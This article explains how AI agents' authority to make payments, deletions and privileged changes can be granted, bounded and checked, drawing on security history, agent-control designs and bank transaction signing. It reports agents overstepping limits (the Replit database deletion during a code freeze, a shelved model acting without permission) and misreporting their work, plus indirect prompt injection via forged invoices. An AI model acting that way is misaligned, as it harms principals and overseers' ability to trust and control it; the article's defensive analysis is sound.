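# Action authority for AI agents: who may trigger payments, deletions and privileged operations, and how that right is limited and checked

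## What is action authority, and which operations need it?

Action authority is the explicit right to cause a particular external effect, such as a payment, a deletion or a change of access rights. It comes from a person or institution entitled to grant it. Who holds this right has become a practical question because of AI agents, programs in which a large language model (a system that generates text) chooses steps and carries them out through other software. An agent can look up an order, write to a customer, alter a database or move money. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and gets its authority from.

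Suppose a company, the principal, runs an agent in accounts payable, the office that pays suppliers' bills. The agent reads incoming invoices, compares them with purchase orders and proposes payments. It proposes paying Alder Supplies €4,200 for invoice 881. Whether the payment is a good idea is a separate question from whether the agent may make it, but software built around language models makes the two easy to confuse.

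### From text to effect

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it written descriptions of tools, which are functions in other software, and of the parameters each tool takes. In the usual sequence, which Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* describes, the model determines whether a tool would help and, if so, outputs structured data that names the tool and fills in its parameters. The developer's application then runs the tool and returns the result to the model. For invoice 881, the structured data might name a function called "pay invoice" and give the supplier, invoice number, amount, currency and destination account. This data is a proposed action, meaning an operation with all its arguments that the model has requested but no system has yet carried out.

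The executor is the component that produces the effect, in this case the company's payment service. It holds credentials, the keys or passwords that the bank accepts. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent's output is no longer necessarily the end of a computation and can become the input to a mechanism that has credentials and commits transactions. The paper also points out that the final operation may differ materially from the request. For example, a manager who tells the agent to pay this week's invoices has named no amount or bank account, and planning steps and retrieved documents supply those details later.

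How much harm generated text can do therefore depends on what the system around the model can do with it. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database. Side effects are changes outside the model's own text, such as money moved, data deleted, a message sent or access granted. Developers now routinely build for them, and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* lists creating invoices and sending emails among the ordinary uses of function calling. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to software. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created for it between November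 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions.

### Identity, capability, authority and correctness

Four things about the €4,200 payment are easy to confuse, because a transaction that goes through seems to confirm all of them at once.

Authentication verifies the identity of whoever makes a request. The payment service, for example, can use a password or a cryptographic key to verify that a request came from the accounts-payable agent. This check is necessary, but as Surapani and colleagues stress, knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform that action for that person or task.

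Capability, in the everyday sense, is what the credentials technically allow, which is often far more than the job requires. Many services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf. OAuth describes permissions with short labels such as "email.send", which lets the holder send email but does not specify the recipients, content or task the user had in mind. A payment credential may likewise work for any amount to any account.

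Authority is what the principal has permitted. A company may permit its agent to pay only listed suppliers, even though the agent's credential would also let it pay other accounts. A grant is a checkable record that gives action authority within a stated scope. The scope limits the operation, target, arguments, amount, number of uses, duration and onward delegation.

Correctness is whether the action is a good idea. Alder may have sent the same invoice twice, or the goods may never have arrived. Wu and colleagues note that their own authorization scheme does not establish that the system captured the human's intent correctly, that the supporting evidence is true or that the outcome will be right. An action can be authorized without being correct, and vice versa. An agent can pay a duplicate invoice while acting within its authority. It can also pay a bill that is due when the company has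 only allowed it to prepare drafts, and that payment is unauthorized even though nobody loses money.

An agent may still be able to perform an operation after a user has withdrawn its authority to do so. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, describes a widely reported accident in July 2025, when a coding agent on the platform Replit erased a live database on the ninth day of an eleven-day project. Live records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies disappeared. The user had repeatedly declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, which withdrew the agent's authority in words. But a single credential still gave access to both the test system and the live one.

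*Before the Tool Call* (2026) concludes that the gap between what agents can do and what they should do is a problem of authorization, not alignment (the effort to train models to behave as people want). That is true of the Replit deletion, but not in general. An agent with the correct permissions can still make a bad choice within them, as in the duplicate invoice case.

Authority can also be granted in parts. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate the rights to access data, draw inferences, use tools and act, and they distinguish recommendation, decision and execution. Their terms are their own, not a standard, but the distinction is useful in practice. Under the scheme in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent whose reliability is in doubt may keep the right to analyse and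 recommend but lose the right to execute. The accounts-payable agent could then keep matching invoices while a clerk released the payments.

### Financial, destructive and privileged operations

Explicit authority matters mostly for three classes of operation. Financial operations move money or commit the principal to pay it, for example by paying a supplier's invoice or refunding a customer. Destructive operations remove or overwrite something of value, for example by dropping a database table or deleting a mailbox. Privileged operations use or change administrative rights over a system, for example by making a user an administrator or replacing the root key, the master credential on which other credentials depend. The classes overlap, and an operation's class alone does not determine how much control it needs, since a €3 refund and a €3 million transfer are both financial. The level of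 control should depend on a few properties that can occur in any class.

Irreversibility is the most obvious reason for an operation to need action authority. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, treats the side effects of execution as irreversible in general. This is too sweeping, because a backup can restore a deleted file and a supplier can return an overpayment. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which looks at agents' actions much as an insurer would, gives a more usable definition. An action bears a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities of what happens next in some designated part of the outside world, and if the agent alone cannot freely and immediately reverse the change within agreed limits of time and cost. The €4,200 payment to Alder meets the second condition,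 because the company can ask for the money back but the agent cannot make Alder return it.

The same work pairs each risky action with a safe default that serves the same purpose but commits to less. "Pay invoice" becomes a draft payment for approval, and "drop table" becomes a logged proposal. Somebody still has to judge which actions are reversible, and the agent's own opinion is poor evidence. After the Replit deletion, the agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

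The next factor is the size of the possible loss, which must include losses from repeated actions. A single payment of €4,200 may be tolerable for the company, but forty in an afternoon total €168,000, and each one looks ordinary.

Operations can also affect third parties, and a principal can accept risks for itself but not for people who never agreed to them. If the agent pays the wrong account, Alder goes unpaid and a stranger has the money. UT Austin sorts operations partly by their effects on third parties. An agent may run tests automatically in its own copy of a project, and may share an easily withdrawn draft if the agent notifies someone. Emails, published grades and software releases reach outsiders, so a person must approve the exact action. Deleting data or replacing a root key requires two people or an emergency procedure.

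An operation's price does not show whether it changes permissions. Raising an agent's payment limit or adding a bank account to the list of approved suppliers costs nothing, but either can make later losses possible. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether an imaginary user, O'Hara, could access file X. The answer depends on O'Hara's present rights, but also on whether O'Hara can change the rule on who may read the file, whether O'Hara can change who may change that rule, and so on. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, lets an agent request actions but not alter policy or issue approvals. Otherwise the agent could approve its own payments, which would violate separation of duty, the rule that no single party may both request and authorize a sensitive operation.

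### When a read is an effect

Reading can cause harm by disclosing information. In UT Austin's lecture, agents may inspect files and logs automatically under limited credentials, which is reasonable as long as the contents are not passed on. Saltzer and Schroeder list unauthorized release of information first among security violations, ahead of unauthorized modification, and give an airline as an example. A reservation clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his own flights. Printing the list alters no record, but the airline may want to withhold it from the reservation clerk so that a request from the police goes to the correct level of management.

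AI agents make such disclosures easier because they combine tools. Surapani and colleagues list this threat, in which an agent pairs a permitted read with a tool that transmits data. Suppose the accounts-payable agent may open the supplier file, which holds everyone's bank details, and may also email suppliers about their invoices. Each permission is sensible by itself, but together they let the agent email the whole file to Alder without making a payment or deleting anything. For this reason, their definition of a tool invocation covers any model-mediated request that makes an outside system read, retrieve, transmit or write information. Requiring a new human decision for every lookup would be impractical, but a grant that covers reading should also specify where the contents may go.

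### What computer security had already worked out

Earlier time-sharing computers raised the same difficulty, because programs acted for many users at once and some had bad intentions.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, considered the threat from a malicious user with legitimate access to a shared machine. Perimeter defences do not stop someone already inside, so his panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. One commercial operating system of the time, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, was too large to meet the last requirement. In an agent system the corresponding part is the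 enforcement point, the component outside the model that allows or refuses a proposed action. A large language model could hardly serve as the enforcement point, if only because nobody can analyse one completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder added two principles that recur in nearly every later design. Least privilege means that each program and user works with the smallest set of rights the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. If the system saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, it must update that result when someone's authority changes. For example, if a company suspends a supplier at noon, the system should not rely on a check made that morning to approve a payment at one o'clock.

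A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at the computing company Tymshare. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. That directory also held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. Every component worked as its designers intended. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permissions, with no way to keep them separate.

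An agent that reads invoices is in much the same position. Its right to pay comes from the company, but much of what it reads comes from suppliers, and both arrive as text. A line in a forged invoice announcing a new bank account can redirect the money. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which instructions placed in content an agent reads change what the agent does. Surapani and colleagues class it as a variant of the confused deputy. *AIRGuard* (2026), a guard that sits between an agent and its tools, starts from the rule that content from any source may inform the agent, but only the user's task, trusted policy or explicit consent can authorize a side effect.

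Hardy's remedy was the capability in a stricter, technical sense, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named on it. Tymshare had first tried a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and the user would hand over another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it to hand over. A ticket both identifies the object and conveys the right to access it, whereas an access control list attaches the names of permitted users to each object and leaves programs to refer to the object by name. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two approaches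 differ fundamentally. Capabilities do not remove every danger, though, because an agent that properly holds a ticket to pay Alder can still use it to pay a false invoice in Alder's name.

### Invoice 881 from proposal to record

The payment passes through four stages, and a different component is responsible for each. At the proposal stage, the agent reads the invoice, finds a matching order and outputs a request to pay Alder Supplies €4,200 to the account on file. The agent's role ends there, and the company is not yet obliged to act on the request.

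Authorization happens at the enforcement point. Suppose the finance director has issued a grant that lets the agent pay suppliers on the approved list, up to €5,000 an invoice, until the end of the quarter. The enforcement point compares the operation, supplier, account, amount and date with that grant, and invoice 881 is within its limits. An invoice for €5,200 would not be, whatever reasons the agent gave. Wu and colleagues split this stage further. The decision to allow an action produces a record that cannot itself be used to carry out the action. A separate step may then issue a grant that covers only that action and can be used only once. Effect binding ties an approval to one exact operation, so permission to pay Alder €4,200 cannot be used for another payment.

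The payment service executes the payment by presenting its credential to the bank and sending the order. Even if the payment is permitted, the connection may drop after the order is sent, so nobody knows whether the bank accepted it. *Agenra* counts such an attempt against the agent's quota and does not reverse anything. That is strict on the agent, but a careless second attempt could pay Alder twice.

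The record covers every stage. UT Austin recommends a receipt for every effect, listing the intended action, its predicted result, the identity of the approval, the conditions checked at the last moment, and the effects then observed in the outside system. For invoice 881, the last entry is the bank's transaction reference, which the company can look up without relying on the agent's report. If the goods never arrive, the receipt will show that the payment was within the agent's authority, even though the company should not have made it. The company then needs to fix how it matches invoices to deliveries, not the agent's permissions.

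## Why does a model's output, a governance approval or a good test score not grant permission to act?

The finance director's grant covered invoice 881, but many organisations that run agents have no equivalent. They rely instead on the agent's request for a payment, a review board's approval of the agent, and the agent's good test scores. Each of these can be a good reason to let an agent act, but none means that someone with the authority to approve a particular payment has done so.

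### The model's output is a request

An agent's tool call is a request, but if a developer writes the receiving software to run every well-formed request, no component checks whether a payment is allowed. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, warns that a bank's authority can shift to a model's behaviour in this way without anyone noticing. An attached working paper by GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, distinguishes a model's output from a recommendation, which people are free to ignore, and from a determination, which is the institution's own decision under stated rules on whether an action may proceed. Even a highly confident recommendation is not a determination, because a different mechanism has to produce the determination. Sprung discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent,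 so the case for banks building a separate layer to make determinations comes from an interested party, but the distinction holds whether or not a bank uses such a product.

The wording of a request also leaves much of the action unspecified. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines an action by its operation, object, content, acting party, tool and time, because the same text can be part of very different actions. "Notify the customer" may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval.

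Developers often try to limit an agent through its system prompt, the text that instructs the model before the work begins. The company might write there that the agent must never pay more than €5,000 without asking. Models usually follow such instructions, so a larger payment becomes less likely. But the model receives the instruction as text, just as it receives an invoice, and the payment service stays the same. If the agent requests €5,200 anyway, its credential still works. The Replit user's code freeze was also only an instruction to the model. A limit at the enforcement point applies however the model interprets its instructions.

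In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking for the user's permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe, and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. An agent's own statement that the user agreed to something is therefore weak evidence of permission.

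The model's failure to stay in scope was connected with its greater persistence. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short, and that Jain described the balance between persistence and staying in scope as difficult. In accounts payable, an agent persistent enough to get past a broken supplier portal may also get past a payment block. The news reports give no figures for how often the model overstepped. Still, OpenAI controls the model's training and could not get it to stay in scope reliably enough for release, and a company that only writes a system prompt has much less control.

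### A governance review approves a system

In a governance review, an organisation decides whether to use a system, and for what. The US federal government has a formal version, the "authorization to operate", under the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agency classifies a system by the harm that a failure could cause, selects and installs security controls, and has an assessor test them. A senior manager, the authorizing official, reviews the results and a plan for fixing the remaining weaknesses, then decides whether the agency can accept the risk of running the system. The approval usually has conditions and often an end date, and the agency continues to monitor the system afterwards.

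Suppose an agency grants its payment system an authorization to operate in January, and in June the system receives a request to pay a contractor $80,000. The January decision established only that the system was secure enough to process payments. The official who made it had not seen the contract, the work delivered or the sum owed. Federal law separately requires a certifying officer to certify a payment before a disbursing officer makes it, and the certifying officer answers for its legality. The authorization to operate cannot replace that certification.

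An AI review board's approval has the same limit. "Approved for use in accounts payable" describes a system and a kind of work, and an enforcement point could not use it to decide whether to release €4,200 to Alder. Model validation does not give banks this permission either. As GOLDAi explains, the model risk guidance US banking regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI and refers banks to their wider risk management. A separate, non-binding industry framework has 230 control objectives. Meeting all of them would give a bank good evidence about its controls, but it would not give the bank an order to pay Alder.

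A governance review can set the rules and ceilings under which other people issue grants. The company's board might decide that only the finance director may issue grants, that no grant may exceed €5,000 an invoice, that the agent may pay only approved suppliers, and that payments stop if the monitoring fails. Armesto and Kolb observe that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every act, and they call the resulting set of permitted actions a delegation envelope. In their example, a travel agent program may rebook a trip by itself if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. An international trip or a larger fare increase goes to a person.

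People's time is also better spent setting rules than watching every action. GOLDAi cites a Financial Stability Board report which accepts that real-time human monitoring of agents does not scale, and which recommends that people concentrate on designing rules and handling referred cases. One bank in the report has an agent that proposes rules for detecting fraud, and the bank's analysts approve each rule before it is used. The analysts exercise their authority over the rule, which then applies to many transactions.

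A board can approve a system and grant it permission to act at the same meeting. If the board has the authority to let the agent pay listed suppliers up to €5,000 an invoice until the end of the quarter, and the minutes record that permission, they contain a grant as well as an approval, because software could check a payment against those terms.

### A test score describes a set of cases

An agent that handles 99.9% of payments correctly makes about 10 errors in 10,000. If errors are independent, the chance of completing all 10,000 without one is 0.999^10,000, or roughly 1 in 22,000, and the score does not identify which payments are wrong. Errors may also come in clusters. A fraudster who discovers a type of forged invoice that the agent always accepts can send forty of them, and an average over ordinary invoices will not predict the loss.

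Even an average error rate takes many tests to establish. If an agent makes no errors in 3,000 test payments, the company can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 0.1%, and this limit applies only to payments like those in the test.

The rate also gives no information about whether anyone ordered a particular payment. If an agent that may only prepare drafts makes 10,000 payments and gets 9,990 right, its accuracy is still 99.9%, and all 10,000 are unauthorized. The table sets authority against correctness for a grant that covers approved suppliers up to €5,000 an invoice:

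| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorized** | The agent pays Alder €4,200 for goods that arrived. | The agent pays Alder €4,200 again because the same bill came with a new invoice number. |
| **Not authorized** | The agent pays a genuine bill of €5,200 that is due. | The agent pays a forged bill of €5,200 to an account that is not on the list. |

A test that checks only whether the right supplier received the right amount would pass both payments in the "Correct" column. The €5,200 bill was genuine, but paying it still needed a check at the enforcement point and perhaps a higher limit.

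Armesto and Kolb use "misclosure" for cases in which an output would pass a test of competence, but some condition on the task, evidence, method or authority was missing or violated, so the institution cannot ratify the output or the agent wrongly carries it out. One of several measures they propose for detecting such cases is the false-autonomy rate, the share of unauthorized actions that the agent executes without first referring them to someone else. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 payments, including 300 it has no authority to make. It refers 280 of those and makes the other 20 itself, so its false-autonomy rate is 20 out of 300, or 6.7%. If all 20 bills were genuine, an accuracy test would record no errors.

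An agent could reduce its false-autonomy rate to zero by referring every case, so that rate has to be read alongside measures of unnecessary caution. One is the over-escalation rate, the share of cases that the agent refers although it could have proceeded alone. If the agent in the example also refers 700 payments that are within its grant, its over-escalation rate is 7%. Only 280 of its 980 referrals are then necessary, an escalation precision of 29%. At two minutes each, the referrals take reviewers nearly 33 hours. Armesto and Kolb would count this time as ratification burden, the human seconds spent per authorized action. They also propose measuring the time from the start of a task to the first authorized action, and the share of reversible actions that the agent can undo within a set time.

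*Toward a Science of Intent*, a research agenda that reports no measurements, proposes an experiment that could separate failures of authority from failures of ability. Testers would change one condition at a time, for example by giving the agent a role that may draft but not execute. They would then compare a model that gets more computing time with the same model under explicit written limits. If the failures persist with more computing time but disappear under explicit limits, a lack of reasoning did not cause them. The answer key would be hard to write because somebody has to decide what was authorized in each case. The proposed measures include disagreement between human reviewers.

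### Authority that grows with a track record

A serious objection to separating scores from permission is that companies let employees' authority grow with their record. A new clerk may begin with a limit of €500 and reach €5,000 after a year of good work. Refusing to do the same for an agent means people keep reviewing payments that the agent would have got right. A similar argument applies to the agent's confidence, since an invoice that matches its order in every detail seems to need less scrutiny than one the agent can match only by guessing.

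Armesto and Kolb's framework has room for both ideas. In one version of their delegation envelope, an agent may carry out action *a* if

Pr(all four conditions hold for *a*) ≥ α(R(*a*)).

The four conditions concern the task, evidence, method and authority. R(*a*) is the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. A draft might need a probability of 0.9 and a payment 0.999. This is the probability that all four conditions hold, including that the institution permits the payment, so it differs from the agent's confidence that paying Alder is a good idea. If the agent clearly lacks permission to pay, the probability is low even if the agent is certain that Alder deserves the money.

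Having a model estimate the probability is still risky because a persuasive invoice may raise the estimate. For many payments, the company can avoid this risk by looking up the facts instead, such as whether Alder is on the approved list and whether €4,200 is below €5,000.

The framework requires more than a good track record before a routine that an agent performs often can become eligible for absorption into its normal behaviour. Once absorbed, the routine's limits no longer have to be spelled out each time. To be eligible, the agent must have complied with those limits at a sufficiently high rate, with confidence intervals to show how certain that rate is. The routine must remain stable when testers vary its wording or conditions, and people must be able to monitor it and contain foreseeable failures. The institution still has to set the thresholds for these conditions.

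Similarly, the clerk's limit went up because a manager reviewed a year of good work and decided to raise it. An agent's score can be a condition in a rule that sets its limit. For example, the finance director could set the limit at €10,000 per invoice if an independent audit of the agent's last 5,000 payments found an error rate below 0.1% and no unauthorized payments, and at €5,000 otherwise. The agent's authority would still come from the director's rule, which the director could change or withdraw, and the same score would have no effect at a company without such a rule.

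This explains where authority comes from, but the objection still has some force because anyone who can influence the score can now influence the limit. A dishonest supplier could send hundreds of small, genuine invoices to raise the score, then one large false one. The audit therefore needs much the same protection as the payment limit, and the agent's own stated confidence is a poor substitute for the audit.

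Track records also go out of date when the model changes, which can happen quickly, as OpenAI's releases in late 2026 show. GPT-6 Astra was released in early September, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that in OpenAI's evaluations it was more likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorized scope. By the end of the month, OpenAI had held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it fell short on staying in scope. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that it is more likely than its own predecessor to stay in scope. OpenAI's example of suitable work for Terra is reading incoming invoices and entering the details into accounting software.

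OpenAI released GPT-6.2, the next Astra model to reach the public, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests a weaker guide to behaviour at work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers testing of the earlier model, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A rule that rewards a good record should therefore specify the model version and kind of work the record covers, and restart the count when either changes.

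### Attested facts in the Zero-Trust Action Hub

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a way to make scores and other facts conditions for granting permission to act. The approach is modelled on how institutions control professionals. A doctor may reason freely about a patient, but a prescription for a controlled drug depends on records and licences that other bodies verify. Similarly, in the paper's proof-of-concept software, the Zero-Trust Action Hub, the agent plans freely but has no authority to execute designated high-risk actions. It collects evidence from independent services and delivers it to the hub.

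Suppose a coding agent has finished a new feature. Before deploying it to the live system, the agent declares this intent to the hub, which returns a random, unique intent identifier and a list of required evidence. The agent then contacts three services, which report on the automated tests, the code review and a security scan. Each replies with an attestation, a statement of fact signed with the service's own private cryptographic key. The signature covers the facts, the name of the service, the intent identifier and an expiry time. If the agent alters a test result or reuses last week's attestation for today's deployment, the attestation fails the hub's checks.

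When the agent submits the attestations, the hub verifies each signature, confirms that the intent identifier matches, and checks that no attestation has expired or is missing. It applies the deployment rule only after these checks pass. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code. The rule also requires at least two approvals, no unresolved review comments, and no security weaknesses rated critical or high. The hub denies requests by default, and it denies this one if any condition fails. If all the conditions hold, it carries out the deployment or issues a signed token limited to that action. Either way, it records the decision and the evidence in a log in which later changes are detectable.

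In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the test service reports coverage of 94.2%, which satisfies one condition. The hub would still refuse if there were only one approval, even if coverage were 99%. The score affects the decision through a rule that someone wrote in advance. An audit service could attest an agent's error rate in the same way, and the finance director's €10,000 rule could then use that figure.

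An organisation can also prevent some authorized mistakes by making certain attested facts a condition of the grant. If the rule for paying Alder required the warehouse to attest that the goods had arrived, the agent would no longer have the authority to pay for missing goods.

Salfeld-Nebgen admits several limits. The hub governs only the actions an organisation has designated, so the organisation has to decide which ones are high-risk. The hub can verify that a service signed a statement but not that the statement is true, so a compromised service or stolen key undermines every condition that relies on it. A fact may change between the check and the action, and the expiry time only limits that interval. The rule itself may be wrong. The hub also cannot check whether the declared intent matches what the principal wanted, and an agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy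 their rules. Collecting the evidence takes time and engineering work, which may be too much for routine operations.

Weak tests can also satisfy the deployment rule's coverage requirement. The agent cannot forge the test service's signature, but a coding agent may have written the tests. If they run most of the code but check almost nothing, coverage can still be high, and the service would be signing an accurate figure. The rule requires two approvals but doesn't specify who may give them, which matters if another AI model can act as a reviewer.

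### Combined judgments in AgentBound

The Zero-Trust Action Hub combines facts from several sources, while AgentBound combines judgments based on rules from several parties. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026), which describes AgentBound, starts with an agent that has permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund below that amount may still need a manager's agreement or fall in a period when the company has suspended refunds. The paper treats such conditions as governance, separate from authorization, although a detailed grant could include many of them.

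AgentBound evaluates each proposed action against three things. The first is delegated authorization, which covers what the agent's credentials and spending limits allow. The second is a "behavioral constitution", a set of rules the agent's owner has signed, including when to refer a decision to a person. The third is a "site action contract", which describes what the action does in the receiving system, including its risk and whether it is reversible. Each evaluation produces a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. If two evaluations permit a payment and the third requires review, the payment waits for review. All restrictions and duties attached to the verdicts also apply.

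In one example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. Its delegated authorization permits the launch, but the owner's constitution requires review, so the final verdict is review and a person must approve. That approval would meet the constitution's requirement but could not widen the delegated authorization, so if the agent had no right to launch campaigns, approval under the constitution could not give it that right.

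An owner may write a rule that sends a payment for review when the model's confidence is low. High confidence can satisfy that rule, but because of how verdicts are combined, it cannot override a denial or review that another rule requires. The rule is only as reliable as the confidence figure, and Kaul and colleagues include manipulation of that figure among the attacks they consider, though they do not intend AgentBound to prevent prompt injection itself. They have designed a benchmark to measure, among other things, the share of rule-breaking actions that get through, but they have not yet published results.

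Under AgentBound, an agent with an excellent record would gain authority only when its owner issued new documents. For agents that run on a schedule, the system fetches the owner's current constitution before each run, so a change takes effect at the next run. To raise the accounts-payable agent's limit from €5,000 to €10,000, however, the owner would have to change the delegated authorization, which contains the spending limit. Relaxing the constitution would not be enough.

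## How do banks tie an approval to one exact payment?

Even if the accounts-payable agent is authorized to pay Alder Supplies €4,200, someone may change the account or the amount before the order reaches the bank. Banks faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because criminals were running software on customers' computers. Their solution was to require a separate approval that works for only one payment, and effect binding for agents follows the same idea.

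### Why logging in does not authorize a transfer

A login establishes who opened a session. Unless the bank checks each payment separately, it treats every order sent during that session as the customer's own. *The Failure of Two-Factor Authentication* (Schneier, 2012) discusses a BBC report on criminals who exploited this. Customers logged in to their bank's real website, where malware in the browser offered them training in a new security system. Meanwhile, money left their accounts and the malware hid the transfers. In a man-in-the-browser attack like this one, malware sits between the customer and the website and can alter what the customer sees and enters. A stronger login would not have helped, because the real customer had logged in. Schneier advises banks to "authenticate the transaction, not the person."

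An attacker can also hijack a session that the customer has already opened. SecuRing's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* (2015) lists session hijacking, malware and phishing among the attacks that a separate approval is meant to stop. An agent that works through a logged-in banking session creates a similar risk without any malware. If a forged invoice leads the agent to request a transfer, the request reaches the bank under the company's login.

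Requiring a code for every payment helps only if customers know what each code is for. Klein (2012), writing for IBM, describes malware called Tatanga that targeted customers of several German banks. After a customer logged in, it displayed a message claiming the bank was checking whether the customer's phone could receive authorization codes. Meanwhile, it ordered a transfer to an account used for moving stolen money. The bank then texted the customer a genuine code for that transfer, and a customer who entered it to complete the supposed check approved the theft.

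### From payment order to execution

The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, explains how a bank should handle such approvals. Suppose a clerk enters Alder's account number and the payment amount on the bank's website, then requests authorization. The bank's server stores these details, starts a new authorization for them, and sends the clerk the account number, the amount and a code, perhaps by text message. The clerk compares the details with the invoice and enters the code on the website. The server checks the code and makes the payment.

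The details the clerk reads must come from the server's copy. If they came from the browser, malware could display Alder's account while the server held a thief's. The server must also enforce the order of the steps, so that nobody can skip approval, and control which approval method applies. OWASP warns that when a bank adds a stronger method to old software, an attacker may be able to submit a payment in the old format and face only the weaker check.

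Each code should work for only one operation. If a single code covered the whole session, malware that captured it could approve further payments without the clerk's knowledge. The code should also expire quickly, because malware can forward it to a criminal who enters it by hand on another machine. The authorization should start again after a set number of wrong codes, which makes guessing harder.

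An attacker may still change the payment after the clerk has requested authorization. In one attack, malware resubmits the payment form in the background with a different account. A badly written server overwrites the original details, and the clerk's code then approves the new ones. In another attack, malware adds new payment details to the message that carries the code, so the server checks the code against the first payment but executes the second. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, because the data change between the check and the action. OWASP recommends canceling the code and restarting the authorization whenever the details change. Just before executing the payment, the server should also check that the user properly authorized it.

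The bank should protect changes to the approval method too. If the clerk changes the phone number that receives codes, OWASP recommends sending a code to the old number first. Otherwise malware could redirect every later approval to a criminal's phone.

Approving a payment should also feel different from logging in. If both use the same kind of one-time password, malware can show a false error after the customer enters one and ask for another, then use the first to log in and the second to authorize a fraudulent payment. Using a different device setting for payments, or clearly telling customers what they are approving, makes this trick harder, although a persuasive criminal may still succeed.

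### What you see is what you sign

The principle "what you see is what you sign", a phrase from the title of a 1998 paper by Landrock and Pedersen, means that approvers must be able to see and acknowledge the important details of what they approve. They have to read those details somewhere that malware on the computer cannot alter, so banks often provide a small separate device. Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, point out that the customer can safely return the one-time code through the infected computer. The computer did not know the code beforehand, and the bank should accept it only for the payment the customer has just read.

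The bank has to decide which payment details are important enough to show. According to OWASP, the choice depends on the risk, the limits of the device and convenience for users. A text message has room for the account number, the amount and the type of transfer. With a card reader that has no connection to the computer, customers must type in the details themselves, so a bank may ask for only the amount and part of the account number.

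Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, many electronic payments need strong customer authentication, which checks at least two of three factors, namely something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. For remote payments, the directive also requires dynamic linking, and technical standards published in 2018 set out how it must work. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, the authentication code must be tied to the amount and payee that the payer specified, and it becomes invalid if either changes.

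A bank can implement this by giving the company a device that computes a code over the payment, using a construction like the one in Kiljan and colleagues' paper:

code = H(*k* | *n* | Alder's account number | 4,200.00)

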